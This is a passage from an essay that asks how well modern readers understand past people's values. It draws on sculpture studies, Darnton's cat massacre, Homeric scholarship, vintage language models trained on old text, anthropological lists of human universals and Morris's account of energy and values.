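Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner (2020) tested whether people today can recognise emotions in sculptures from the ancient Americas. Science News' *Ancient sculptures hint at universal facial expressions across cultures* reports that the sculptures came from Mexico and Central America and were 600 to 3,500 years old. The sculptors had no contact with Europe, so they could not have learned its artistic conventions. From thousands of works, the researchers chose 63 that showed people in one of eight situations, such as holding a baby.

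A group of 325 online workers said which expressions they saw in the photographs, some of which were cropped to hide what was happening. Other participants said what they would expect someone to feel in each situation. The two sets of answers matched for five kinds of expression: pain in torture, strain in heavy lifting, anger in combat, elation in friendly touch and sadness in defeat.

The situations matter because the answers can be checked against them. People will see emotions in almost any face. *Facial icons as indexes of emotions and intentions* describes experiments in which viewers saw emotions in masks from several cultures and in early Japanese clay figures, but seeing an emotion does not show that the maker intended it. Viewers also sometimes disagree. In *Caught on canvas*, Thurtle, Zavagno and colleagues (2026) asked people to sort 116 cropped portraits into six basic emotions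 and got consistent answers for only about half.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Can ancient statues reveal universal facial expressions* reports that several outside experts questioned Cowen and Keltner's findings. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* objects that the main evidence for universal expressions in earlier research came from people matching posed, static faces to a list of labels. Sculptures are also posed and static, and a sculptor may exaggerate a grimace so that viewers recognize it.

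Even if the findings are right, they are weak evidence about values. A viewer may recognise a tortured captive's pain, but the torturer presumably recognised it too, so this kind of understanding doesn't require shared values.

### A joke that nobody gets

Historians have also described cases in which understanding fails, at least at first. Robert Darnton built the title essay of *The Great Cat Massacre* (1984) around a joke that he did not find funny. In Paris in the late 1730s, the apprentices at a printing shop slept in a cold, filthy room and ate scraps, while the master's wife doted on her cat. Alley cats kept the apprentices awake. One apprentice, a gifted mimic, howled from the roof above the master's bedroom for several nights, until the master told the apprentices to get rid of the cats.

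The mistress asked them to be careful with her favourite, *la grise* ("the grey one"), so they killed her first. Then they and the older workers clubbed every cat they could catch, held a mock trial and hanged the survivors. The mistress shrieked when she saw it. The men laughed until they could hardly stand, and they acted it out again and again in the following weeks. One of the workers, Nicolas Contat, later wrote it up as a hilarious episode.

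Darnton thought that this kind of puzzlement was useful, because a joke that a historian doesn't get shows where another culture differs. He tried to explain the humour through its background. French crowds tortured cats at festivals, and people associated cats with witchcraft and sex. By killing *la grise*, the workers could insult their mistress and mock their master, who could hardly punish them because he had ordered the killing himself. A reader who learns this can see the point of the joke, though few will laugh. The historian Roger Chartier objected that Darnton had relied on a single literary account, written more than twenty years later in a comic tradition about the miseries of apprentices, so the massacre may not have happened as Contat told it. But Contat must still have expected his readers to find it funny.

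It is hard to say whether a modern reader who knows the background has understood the workers. Most people can easily understand resenting an employer who treats a pet better than the staff. It is harder to understand why the cats' suffering seems to have hardly mattered to the workers. Their wants are familiar, but how much each one counted, and whose suffering mattered, were very different from what a modern reader would expect.

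### Whether Homer's heroes make decisions

Some scholars, including the classicist Bruno Snell in *The Discovery of the Mind* (1946), have argued that modern readers misunderstand Homer by assuming that his characters decide what to do. Snell pointed out that Homer has no single word for the mind or for the living body. *Sōma*, the later Greek word for a body, means a corpse in Homer. Homer divides mental life among several things, including the *thymos*, which moves people to act, and the *noos*, which sees and plans. Snell concluded that Homer's people did not yet think of themselves as unified selves who were the source of their own decisions. When Achilles is about to kill Agamemnon, the goddess Athena pulls him back by the hair, and Snell reads the decision as coming from her.

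In *Merit and Responsibility* (1960), A. W. H. Adkins argued that Homeric households depended on warriors for their safety, so people gave their highest praise to men who succeeded and despised those who failed, whatever they had intended. In his account, fairness and cooperation earned much weaker praise. If Adkins was right, a reader who forgives a failed Homeric warrior because he did his best is applying a standard that the warrior's companions would not have recognised.

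The philosopher Bernard Williams replied to both in *Shame and Necessity* (1993). He argued that people can have an idea without having a word for it. Athena gives Achilles reasons rather than taking control of him. She tells him that she has come to stop him if he will listen, and promises him three times as many gifts later, and he acts on these reasons. Homer's characters can also decide without a god's help. In the eleventh book of the *Iliad*, Odysseus is alone among the enemy, considers whether to run, and stays.

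Williams also compared how two Homeric characters respond to harm they caused. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus's son Telemachus leaves a storeroom door open, and his enemies get weapons. He says that he alone is to blame, although he did not mean to do it. In the *Iliad*, Agamemnon denies that he was to blame for taking Briseis, because Zeus had clouded his mind, but he still offers compensation. Williams found the same elements here that people use in thinking about responsibility today: someone causes harm, may or may not have meant to, may not have been in a normal state of mind, and may owe the victim something. Different societies combine these elements in different ways. He thought Snell and Adkins found a gap in Homer because they expected a peculiarly modern idea of the moral will.

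Williams's argument about deciding seems stronger than Snell's, because the scene with Odysseus is hard to reconcile with Snell's view. Adkins's claim that Homeric society gave its highest praise to success is harder to dismiss, and it could be true even if Homer's heroes decide things just as we do. But all three had studied the poems closely before forming their views, so none was making a blind prediction. If specialists who have the whole text can disagree about whether its heroes make decisions, an ordinary reader's feeling of having understood Achilles is not strong evidence.

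### What survived and what people read

The old texts people read today are an unrepresentative sample of what people once wrote. Before printing, most texts survived only if people kept copying them. Sophocles wrote more than 120 plays, and only seven survive complete, largely because later teachers chose them for their pupils. Mesopotamian scribes copied the laws of Hammurabi as writing exercises for over a thousand years, according to Discover's *How the Ancient Code of Hammurabi Reveals a Society*. People tend to copy, teach and publish works that still make sense to them, which makes the past look more familiar than it was.

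Nobody knows the real numbers, but an invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose modern readers could easily follow 20 out of 100 ancient works. Copyists, teachers and publishers pass on half of those 20, but only one in twenty of the other 80. Modern readers could then easily follow 10 of the 14 surviving works, or 71%, even though they could have easily followed only 20% of the original 100.

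This problem applies only partly to *Gilgamesh*. The epic was forgotten for about two thousand years, until archaeologists dug up copies at Nineveh in the nineteenth century, so medieval and early modern tastes had no influence on whether it survived. But Mesopotamian scribes had chosen to copy it for many centuries before that, and modern readers have chosen it from a library that contained far more omens than epics. Scholars at Nineveh put great effort into reading omens in the marks on sheep's livers. Few people read these omens for pleasure or cite them as evidence that ancient minds were like ours, although the wish to know the future is familiar.

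Translators can also make a text less strange. Near the end of the *Odyssey*, Odysseus orders the death of twelve enslaved women who had slept with his wife's suitors, and Telemachus hangs them. Many English translators have called these women "maids" or "servants", which makes them sound like employees. Emily Wilson called them slaves in her 2017 translation, and pointed out that some earlier translators had added insults that are not in the Greek. In 1813 the philosopher Friedrich Schleiermacher wrote that a translator can either bring the reader towards the author or bring the author towards the reader. The second approach may produce a more enjoyable book, but it makes it harder for readers to judge how different the author was. The people who rated ancient offences also worked from short English descriptions, in which a translator had already put the parties and the crime into modern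 words.

### Would the past have understood us?

Sotala suggested that people of the distant past would sympathise with a modern effort to eradicate a disease. This cannot be tested directly, but people from very different societies have sometimes interpreted Western classics. In *Shakespeare in the Bush* (1966), the anthropologist Laura Bohannan describes telling the story of *Hamlet* to elders of the Tiv, a farming people in Nigeria. She had expected its main points to be obvious to anyone.

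The elders thought Hamlet's uncle had done well to marry his brother's widow so quickly, because a younger brother ought to look after her. They did not believe in ghosts, so they decided the dead king was an omen sent by a witch. When Bohannan said Hamlet had gone mad, they explained that only witchcraft could cause madness and that only a relative on his father's side could have bewitched him, which pointed to the uncle. By the end they were enjoying the story and offered to teach her what her country's other stories really meant.

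The elders, like Bohannan, assumed that people are much the same everywhere. They could give every character a motive, but it was often the wrong one by Shakespeare's standards, and they approved of a marriage that horrifies Hamlet. A test of whether the past would understand us therefore has to check whether people find the right motives, not just any motive.

### Vintage language models

A vintage language model is trained only on text written before a chosen date, and it may be the closest thing to a reader from the past that anyone can experiment on. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest, released in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931. The team also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on recent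 web pages. Researchers can compare the two to separate the effect of the period from the effects of a model's size and design.

Daniel Göttlich and colleagues made Ranke-4B, a set of four-billion-parameter models with knowledge cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. One published sample from the 1913 model describes homosexual men as victims of a morbid condition. ProgressGym, which Tianyi Qiu and colleagues released in 2024, has models for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. The researchers further trained Meta's modern Llama 3 models on text from each century, so these are not strictly vintage models.

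To test whether people in the past would have understood us, a researcher could describe something people did after a model's cutoff, using words from the model's period. The researcher could ask the model to predict how those people judged the action and what reasons they gave, then score its answers against later surveys and see how much better the modern twin did. Using several cutoffs, as in Ranke-4B, might also show when a modern attitude became predictable.

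Levine and colleagues took a small step in this direction. They used talkie to calculate how improbable the wording was in nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. But this measure doesn't separate new motives from new inventions and vocabulary. The description of a satellite launch might be improbable even if the wish to outdo a rival country was already familiar in 1930.

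The most relevant experiment on moral judgment so far tested people living today. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in the United States and Britain to predict the moral verdicts of either talkie or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Participants knew which kind of model they had and talked with it first. They then completed sentences about moral questions, such as whether a wife should go out to work if her husband earns enough for both of them, giving the model's likely verdict and reason. They had up to three attempts at each of four sentences, with feedback, and an AI judge scored their best attempts from 0 to 5.

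The participants averaged 4.27 for talkie and 4.43 for GPT-5.5, so they predicted the older views almost as well as the modern ones. Their first attempts better show what they expected. One participant guessed that talkie's answer would be that smacking a misbehaving child was "not a good practice", but the answer was that smacking was justifiable because it kept the child from doing worse. Another guessed that the answer would oppose marriage between people of different races because of a "tainted bloodline". The answer did oppose such marriages, but on the grounds that racial differences made for disharmony. The second participant probably did not share that view, and may just have known that such prejudice was common.

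The researchers also made the task easier than real life. They chose questions that made sense in both periods and ran each one through the models several times before settling on a reference answer. They kept only answers that were understandable in present-day words and that a participant could plausibly guess. These rules suit a game, but they remove the strangest answers, much as copyists and translators do. The comparison is rough because GPT-5.5 differs from talkie in size and style as well as period. Yakura and colleagues suggest using the modern twin in future.

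After people talked with talkie, their average rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. Their rating of people today hardly changed, and most did not report changing their own values. In their conversations, they often challenged the model for supporting equality in general while judging particular groups harshly. They recognised the value of equality but disagreed with the model about who it covered.

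### What these models represent

A vintage model is useful only if no later information has leaked into it, and leaks are hard to prevent. Talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and has some information about the Second World War. Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old books to teach it to hold conversations, but they also used two modern Claude models, one to judge its answers and one to practise conversations with it. They acknowledge that using the Claude models gave it some modern habits.

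Asking an ordinary modern model to play someone from the past is much cheaper but works less well. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it when they were written and asked it to continue in the same style. A program that estimates when a text was written assigned the results a wide range of dates, with a peak in the twenty-first century. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one did not help. They then fine-tuned (further trained) a smaller model on a couple of hundred passages from the period. Expert readers saw four answers to the same question and tried to identify the one from a real book. They chose the real passage 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, while guessing would give 25% for each. *Pretraining Language Models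 for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2026) found that models trained from scratch keep historical periods apart better than fine-tuned ones.

In an earlier part of the same study, three experts read individual answers and judged whether each could plausibly have come from a writer in 1914. Even after practice and discussion, they agreed only 79% of the time, which is moderate agreement given that most of their verdicts were "plausible". They found it hard to decide how ethnocentric an answer had to be to fit 1914. Their uncertainty about the attitudes of people barely a century ago is a reason for modern readers to be cautious about how well they understand a much older figure such as Achilles.

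*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, suggests that studying the past may be a better way to understand it than knowing only what people knew then. It has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Some require the model to write a passage that a particular kind of writer might have produced. On these and similar writing tasks, talkie's conversational version scored 32.9, GPT-6 Astra 71.4 and GPT-5.6 71.7, on a scale where real passages from the period average about 90. The scores reflect general ability as well as historical understanding, and talkie is a much smaller model.

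Talkie did better when the researchers measured which answer each model assigned the highest probability. On the writing tasks, its basic version ranked the authentic answer first 24.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% for its modern twin. The stronger modern models wrote better answers but exaggerated how different the past was, using too many *thees* and *thous* and making women too pious. Translators often understate the difference, so a reader who relies on both could overestimate some differences and underestimate others.

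Thierry Poibeau's *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026) raises the deeper objection that these models represent surviving archives rather than past minds or populations. Literacy, genre and preservation affect what an archive contains. Poibeau therefore distinguishes three kinds of claim, each needing more evidence than the one before: claims about texts, claims about how people in a period publicly discussed a subject, and claims about what the population believed. If talkie produces text condemning interracial marriage, that is evidence about what people published, but it doesn't show how a farm worker in 1930 felt about his neighbours' marriage.

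The archive can also contain a period's worst prejudices. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a smaller model continued with an old stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and a larger one invented population figures that contradicted each other. Given a neutral news opening, the larger model continued with a birth announcement. The hostile text shows that such writing was common enough for the models to learn, but not how many Poles agreed with it.

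This method also works only for eras that left enough text. Talkie's training text contains 260 billion tokens. The Thesaurus Linguae Graecae, a digital collection of Greek literature from Homer to the fall of Byzantium, has a little over a hundred million words, less than a thousandth as much, and most of it dates from many centuries after Homer. With current training methods, nobody could build a model like talkie to stand in for Homer's audience.

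## What human societies have in common

Anthropologists can't interview Homer's audience, but they have lived with and written about hundreds of other peoples, some of whom had little contact with outsiders until the twentieth century. If people in all these societies grieve for friends and resent insults, it is less surprising that modern readers can understand Achilles. Anthropologists call a trait a human universal if they find it in all, or nearly all, known societies.

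### Brown's list

The best-known list of universals comes from *Human Universals*, a 1991 book by the anthropologist Donald Brown. In a retrospective titled *HUMAN UNIVERSALS (1991)*, Brown (2017) recalled that he took up the subject partly because he had lost a bet against a colleague who thought that some sex differences in sexual behaviour were universal. Fieldworkers were also refuting some famous supposed exceptions to universals at the time. For example, Ekkehart Malotki showed in 1983 that Benjamin Lee Whorf was wrong to claim that the Hopi of Arizona lacked a sense of time. Brown presented the apparent universals he knew of as a description of an imaginary tribe, the "Universal People".

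Brown did not check each trait he called universal in a random sample of societies. In *Human universals, human nature & human culture*, Brown (2004) acknowledged that most claims of universality rest on loose sampling, and he distinguished several kinds of universal. An absolute universal, such as cooking, occurs among all peoples known to ethnography and history. A near universal has a few known or suspected exceptions. Making fire is a near universal because a very few peoples used fire but did not know how to start it. A conditional universal is an if-then rule, such as "if a culture prefers one hand to the other, it prefers the right." A statistical universal occurs in unrelated societies much more often than chance would predict. For example, many unrelated languages name the pupil of the eye after a little person, apparently because people see small reflections of themselves in each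 other's eyes.

Brown's *Human Universals* (2002), the version of the list that Pinker reprinted, has more than 300 entries, most of which are not values. Many concern language or logic, and others are practices or tools, such as hairstyles, feasting and spears. The motives include fear of death, attachment, pride, envy, sexual jealousy, a preference for one's own children and close kin, and resistance to being dominated. A few entries record that people admire generosity, disapprove of stinginess, and forbid murder and rape. The list also includes the grief and fear of death that Gilgamesh feels, and the pride and desire for revenge that Achilles feels.

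Brown thought three causes explain most universals. Some are useful inventions, such as cooking, that spread with the earliest humans. Some are customs that reflect physical facts. For example, words for relatives reflect who had children with whom. Others come from the way human minds work, and only these are direct evidence of shared motives. Brown also argued that people have a few goals and endless ways of reaching them, which resembles Sotala's model of deep values and learned strategies. He granted that observers see what people do and have to infer their goals, so a list like his is more reliable about practices than about motives.

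### A people without lullabies

Dance is on Brown's list, and researchers long thought that singing to fussy babies was universal too. ASU News' *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal* (2025) reports that the anthropologist Kim Hill spent more than 40 years observing and living among the Northern Aché of Paraguay and never saw them dance or sing to a fussy baby. According to Nautilus' *This plaintive song is from a land without lullabies*, the Aché do sing, but alone, the men mainly about hunting and the women mainly about loved ones who have died.

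Hill and Manvir Singh, whose earlier research had supported the view that dance and lullabies were universal, argued in 2025 that the Northern Aché may have lost both in the twentieth century. Epidemics had killed many of the Aché, and deforestation forced the survivors onto a reservation, which made it harder to pass customs on. UC Davis' *Study Suggests Dance and Lullabies Aren't Universal Human Behaviors* explains that the researchers compare dance and lullabies to making fire, which people have to invent and learn, whereas smiling comes naturally. Singh still thinks humans may have evolved to respond to lullabies.

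Aché parents did soothe their babies, with playful talk, smiles and funny faces. They had lost one way of comforting a child but still wanted to comfort it, which fits Sotala's model well. The case also shows that a single exception can overturn a claim of universality that experts had accepted. Finding this one took decades of fieldwork with one people, and anthropologists have studied few peoples for that long.

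### Weak and strong universals

In 2005 the psychologists Ara Norenzayan and Steven Heine proposed stricter levels of universality. The lowest level is an existential universal, which people everywhere are capable of but may use for different purposes. For example, North American students tended to work longer at a task after succeeding at it, and Japanese students after failing at it. A functional universal serves the same purpose everywhere, but people use it more readily in some societies than in others. People in many societies will pay to punish someone who behaves selfishly, for instance, but how much they will pay varies widely. An accessibility universal serves the same purpose everywhere, and people use it equally readily. One example is the rough sense of number that lets someone see which of two piles is larger without counting.

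To understand Achilles, a reader only has to be capable of wanting revenge, even if the reader seldom wants it and has learned to be ashamed of it. Showing that people share Achilles' priorities as well as his range of motives would require evidence that they turn to revenge about as readily as he did.

### Seven kinds of cooperation

Philosophers disagreed about moral universals long before anyone had collected much evidence. John Locke wrote in 1690 that almost every moral principle is scorned by some society, while Hume thought that people everywhere admire much the same qualities. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, used ethnographic records to test whether moral universals exist. They pointed out that Brown's book gives no data on the moral universals it lists, so they treated his claims as hypotheses.

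The theory of morality as cooperation holds that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, meaning situations in which everyone involved can gain. Its proponents used game theory, which studies such situations mathematically, to identify seven cooperative behaviours. They predicted that people everywhere would approve of all seven: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting what others already possess.

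The researchers sampled 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of material, and at least one trained ethnographer who knew the language had lived there for more than a year. The researchers took 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from this material, and two of the researchers noted whether each paragraph described any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs the first two had found relevant. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they settled the differences by discussion.

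"Is It Good to Cooperate?" found 962 moral judgments of cooperative behaviour in ethnographic records from 60 societies, and 961 of them were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated.

This result is less decisive than it looks, because the coding rules made favourable judgments easy to find. Coders could count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. The rules also defined respect for property narrowly, as not stealing "from your group at least". Curry and colleagues noted that societies differed considerably in who could own what, including whether people could own each other. Under these rules, a report of Achilles' anger at losing Briseis could have counted as respect for property.

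*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the search to 256 societies by using software to count words in 9,653 paragraphs. Each behaviour had its own dictionary, with words such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for heroism. The table shows the share of societies in which each method found each value.

| Behaviour | Coded by hand, 60 societies | Dictionary, same 60 | Dictionary, other 196 |
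|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 90% | 85% | 76% |
| Helping kin | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Deferring to superiors | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Being brave (dictionary: brave or generous) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Dividing disputed goods | 15% | 58% | 43% |

The hand-coded figures are probably too low, because Curry and colleagues found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs. The dictionary figures are too high. In the original 60 societies, human coders marked 138 of the paragraphs as showing family values, while the software flagged 579, including only 110 of the 138. Alfano and colleagues argue that its errors were similar in the other 196 societies, so the true figures there are probably similar too. That seems reasonable, but the software does not distinguish praise from blame,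 so a paragraph calling it bad to help one's family would score the same as one calling it good.

Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs themselves and found apparent exceptions. Pashtun families encouraged children to steal because they saw it as a sign of self-reliance. The !Kung San of southern Africa did not value fighting, and their heroes were healers. One ethnographer described violent-tempered or proud men as misfits among them, which suggests that Achilles would have been a misfit too.

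Researchers who begin with a theory can also miss things that people care about. In a published comment on the 60-society study, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people also care a great deal about sex and the treatment of the dead, which are hard to explain as cooperation. The *Iliad* ends with a father recovering his son's body from Achilles. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* instead starts from traditional lists of acts that people believed would bring divine punishment, to see which moral categories emerge.

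### How people rank their values

Curry and colleagues could record whether a society held a value but not how strongly. They had the impression that societies shared the seven values but ranked them differently. Some put family above the wider group and others did the reverse, and the duty to take revenge was overwhelming in some but gave way to group harmony in others. Rankings can also differ within a single tradition. In another comment on the study, the philosopher David Wong noted that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi thought a son should follow what is right if it conflicts with his father's wishes.

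The psychologist Shalom Schwartz measured how people rank values by asking them to rate several dozen as guiding principles in their lives, from "opposed to my values" to "of supreme importance". He groups the answers into ten broad values, including benevolence (care for the people one deals with often) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). In 2001 Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared average rankings from roughly representative samples in 13 countries, schoolteachers in 56 and college students in 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism usually ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. In 83% of the samples, the ranking had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the shared ranking.

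These surveys are better evidence of shared weights than anything in the ethnographic archive, but they leave room for large disagreements. A country could move tradition from ninth place to fourth and still have a correlation of 0.82 with the shared ranking, by the formula used earlier for ancient penalties. Most of the samples were teachers and students, who have spent years in fairly similar institutions. People may also rate values by how they would like to see themselves. Everyone surveyed lived in the late twentieth century, and Homer's Agamemnon probably would not have ranked power near the bottom, as they generally did.

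### Accidents and intentions

Many psychologists had assumed that people everywhere judge a deliberate wrong more harshly than an accident. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of foragers, herders or farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. Participants heard short stories in which someone hit another person, poisoned a well, took a bag or broke a food taboo. Some versions made the act deliberate or gave the person a motive for it, while others made it an accident or gave the person a reason not to do it. Participants then rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

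Across all ten societies, the odds of a judgment one point harsher were about five times as high when an act was intentional. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and there was no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. In some societies, intent made little or no difference even to judgments of someone who poisoned a village well, which participants considered the most harmful act. But people in all ten societies excused hitting someone in self-defence or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Barrett and colleagues concluded that reasons for acting play some part in moral judgment everywhere, but that their role varies between societies. That makes the use of such reasons at most a functional universal in Norenzayan and Heine's terms.

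People who ignore intentions in a judgment may still understand them. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe people in Madagascar who believe that incest brings catastrophe even when the couple did not know they were related, and that innocent people may suffer for it. These people still distinguish deliberate from accidental wrongs, including incest. Rita McNamara and colleagues found in 2019 that islanders on Yasawa, where custom discourages speculation about other people's thoughts, judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm. When the researchers first got them to think about thoughts, they judged failed attempts more harshly.

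These findings support Williams's reading of Homer, in which societies combine the same elements of responsibility in different ways. They also make it more plausible that Homeric society despised failure regardless of a man's intentions, as Adkins claimed, since some people today also give intentions little weight.

### Unrepresentative samples

*The Weirdest People in the World* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2009) argues that most psychological research cannot reveal differences like these because its participants are too similar. It calls the usual participants WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. One analysis it cites found that 96% of study participants in leading psychology journals came from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population. These participants are often unusual, even in how they see. In one well-known illusion,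 arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal. The effect is strong for American students but almost absent for San foragers of the Kalahari.

Results from the ultimatum game show how samples can mislead researchers about motives. One player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. American students usually offer close to half and often reject low offers, which researchers once took as evidence of a universal taste for fairness. But in a study of 15 small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 26% to 58%. Among the Au and Gnau of New Guinea, some players also rejected offers of more than half. The researchers linked this to local customs that put anyone who accepts a large gift in the giver's debt. Achilles may have refused Agamemnon's treasure for a similar reason, and readers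 who find his refusal strange may themselves be unusual.

Some patterns have held up under wider sampling. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) found that people generally judged a wrong less severely if it happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities approved of it. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* later found roughly the same pattern in Seoul and Los Angeles. Brown's list has a similar entry, that moral sentiments have a limited effective range. So a narrow moral scope may itself be universal, even though societies draw the boundaries in different places.

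### Are broad universals too vague to matter?

Geertz had objected to lists like Brown's in a 1965 essay, *The Impact of the Concept of Culture on the Concept of Man*. He argued that a universal has to be specific enough to tell us something, but the more specific it is, the less likely it is to be true of everyone. Every people may have religion, for example, but Aztec priests cut the hearts out of human victims, while the Zuñi of New Mexico danced to ask kindly gods for rain. A definition of religion broad enough to cover both leaves out most of what either people cared about.

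Every society forbids murder, as Brown notes, but societies disagree about which killings count as murder. Tang law, for example, punished the killing of an innocent slave lightly. A reader who knows only that a society forbids murder cannot tell whether it would allow human sacrifice, duels or infanticide.

Brown's defenders can reply that even a vague list rules out many possible minds. Charles Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people were reared under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. No known society is like this, and none consists of people who feel no attachment to anyone and do not care what others think of them.

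Each side seems right about a different comparison. Brown's list distinguishes humans from Darwin's bees, but it does little to distinguish the Aztecs from the Zuñi. Whether human values have stayed stable since Homer's time is a question about differences between human societies. A society could go from sacrificing captives to campaigning for their rights without gaining or losing any trait on Brown's list.

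### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in about 350 societies. The statistician Francis Galton asked how many of those societies had developed their customs independently, a question anthropologists now call Galton's problem. Neighbouring peoples copy each other, and related peoples inherit customs from the same ancestors, so ten societies with the same rule may be evidence of only one invention.

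A standard formula estimates how much information a sample of similar societies provides. If *n* societies fall into groups of *m*, and members of the same group resemble each other with a correlation of *r*, the sample provides about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent societies. For example, if 60 societies form 12 groups of five and *r* is 0.5, they count as 60/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 20, independent societies. If members of each group were identical, they would count as only 12.

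Curry and colleagues used a sample designed to reduce this problem, but acknowledge that it does not remove it. The work they looked at was published between 1704 and 2009, with an average date of 1961. By then traders, missionaries and colonial officials had reached most of the world, and may have spread some of the values that ethnographers recorded. Brown suggested comparing societies with as little shared history as possible. His example was film from the 1930s of the first meetings between Australian prospectors and people in an isolated valley in highland New Guinea. The two groups were strikingly different, but had much in common that neither could easily have borrowed from the other.

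Such comparisons support the view that people today share a wide range of motives. They are much weaker evidence that values stayed constant, because they compare places rather than periods. If most societies came to care less about revenge as they came under state control, a later survey could show close agreement among them and no sign of the change.

Shared ancestry partly gets around this problem. The ancestors of the prospectors and the highlanders separated tens of thousands of years ago, so a motive found in both groups probably either existed before the separation or developed independently in each. For something as basic as attachment to one's children, the first explanation is much more likely. But this reasoning works best for motives that nobody doubts Homer's audience had, and it can't show how much weight that audience gave each motive or whose interests they took into account.

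## How values changed as human power grew

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the archaeologist and historian Ian Morris compared the values of different periods over the last twenty thousand years. He argued that human values have changed fundamentally twice, each time because people had found a way to get much more energy from the world around them.

### Three ways of getting energy

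Morris begins with a cultural misunderstanding from 1982, when he was a student on his first dig in Greece. He saw an old man riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him, bent under a bulging sack. Another student asked the man why his wife wasn't riding, and he answered that she didn't have a donkey. Morris admits the man may have been joking at the students' expense. But he thinks the man found the arrangement natural because his values came from a world of farming, while the students' values came from a world of coal and oil. Geertz or Darnton would have tried to understand the man from within his own culture, but Morris wanted to explain him by finding the cause of his values.

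He divides societies into foragers, who live on wild plants and animals; farmers, who domesticate them; and users of fossil fuels. In a 2015 article for PBS, *What do monkeys and humans have in common*, he gives typical figures for the energy each kind of society captures, including food and fuel. The table lists these figures beside the attitudes he attributes to each kind of society in his book.

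| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per person per day, in kilocalories | 5,000–10,000 | 10,000–30,000 | 50,000–200,000 |
| Political inequality | bad | good | bad |
| Wealth inequality | bad | good | middling |
| Gender inequality | middling | good | bad |
| Violence | middling | middling to bad | bad |

Energy use per person grew fortyfold from the lowest forager figure to the highest modern one. This is a useful rough measure of how much human capability grew, because almost everything people do to the world takes energy.

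Foragers resist anyone who tries to take charge. When the anthropologist Richard Lee asked a Kalahari hunter about chiefs, the man replied that they were all headmen, each one "headman over himself". The philosopher John Danaher, who summarised Morris's book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, writes that foragers mock, criticise or shun people who act superior. They also own little, because they have to carry it. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, if everyone has the same, to 1, if one person has everything. Morris gives an average of 0.25 for foragers and 0.48 for farming societies. Most farming societies had slaves or serfs and held that people were born to different stations.

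The figures for violence are more uncertain. Morris estimates that about one forager in ten died violently, compared with fewer than one person in a hundred today. Anthropologists could easily have missed violence at the foragers' rate. In a band of twelve people who live about thirty years each, someone dies every two and a half years on average. If a tenth of those deaths are violent, the band has one killing every 25 years, and few anthropologists stay for more than two years.

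Morris summarises his explanation as "each age gets the thought it needs". More energy supports larger and denser populations, which need new kinds of organisation. People try out different values, and societies whose values suit the new conditions grow, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators. In the 2022 interview *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, from 80,000 Hours, he says that nobody could run the court of Louis XIV in the Kalahari Desert. But farmers needed irrigation, roads and ports, and societies that organised this work from the top down did better. Landowners also needed more workers than they could attract with wages, so they used force, and in time people came to see forced labour as right. Morris argues that industrial economies are too complicated to run well this way, so societies that let people make their own decisions do better.

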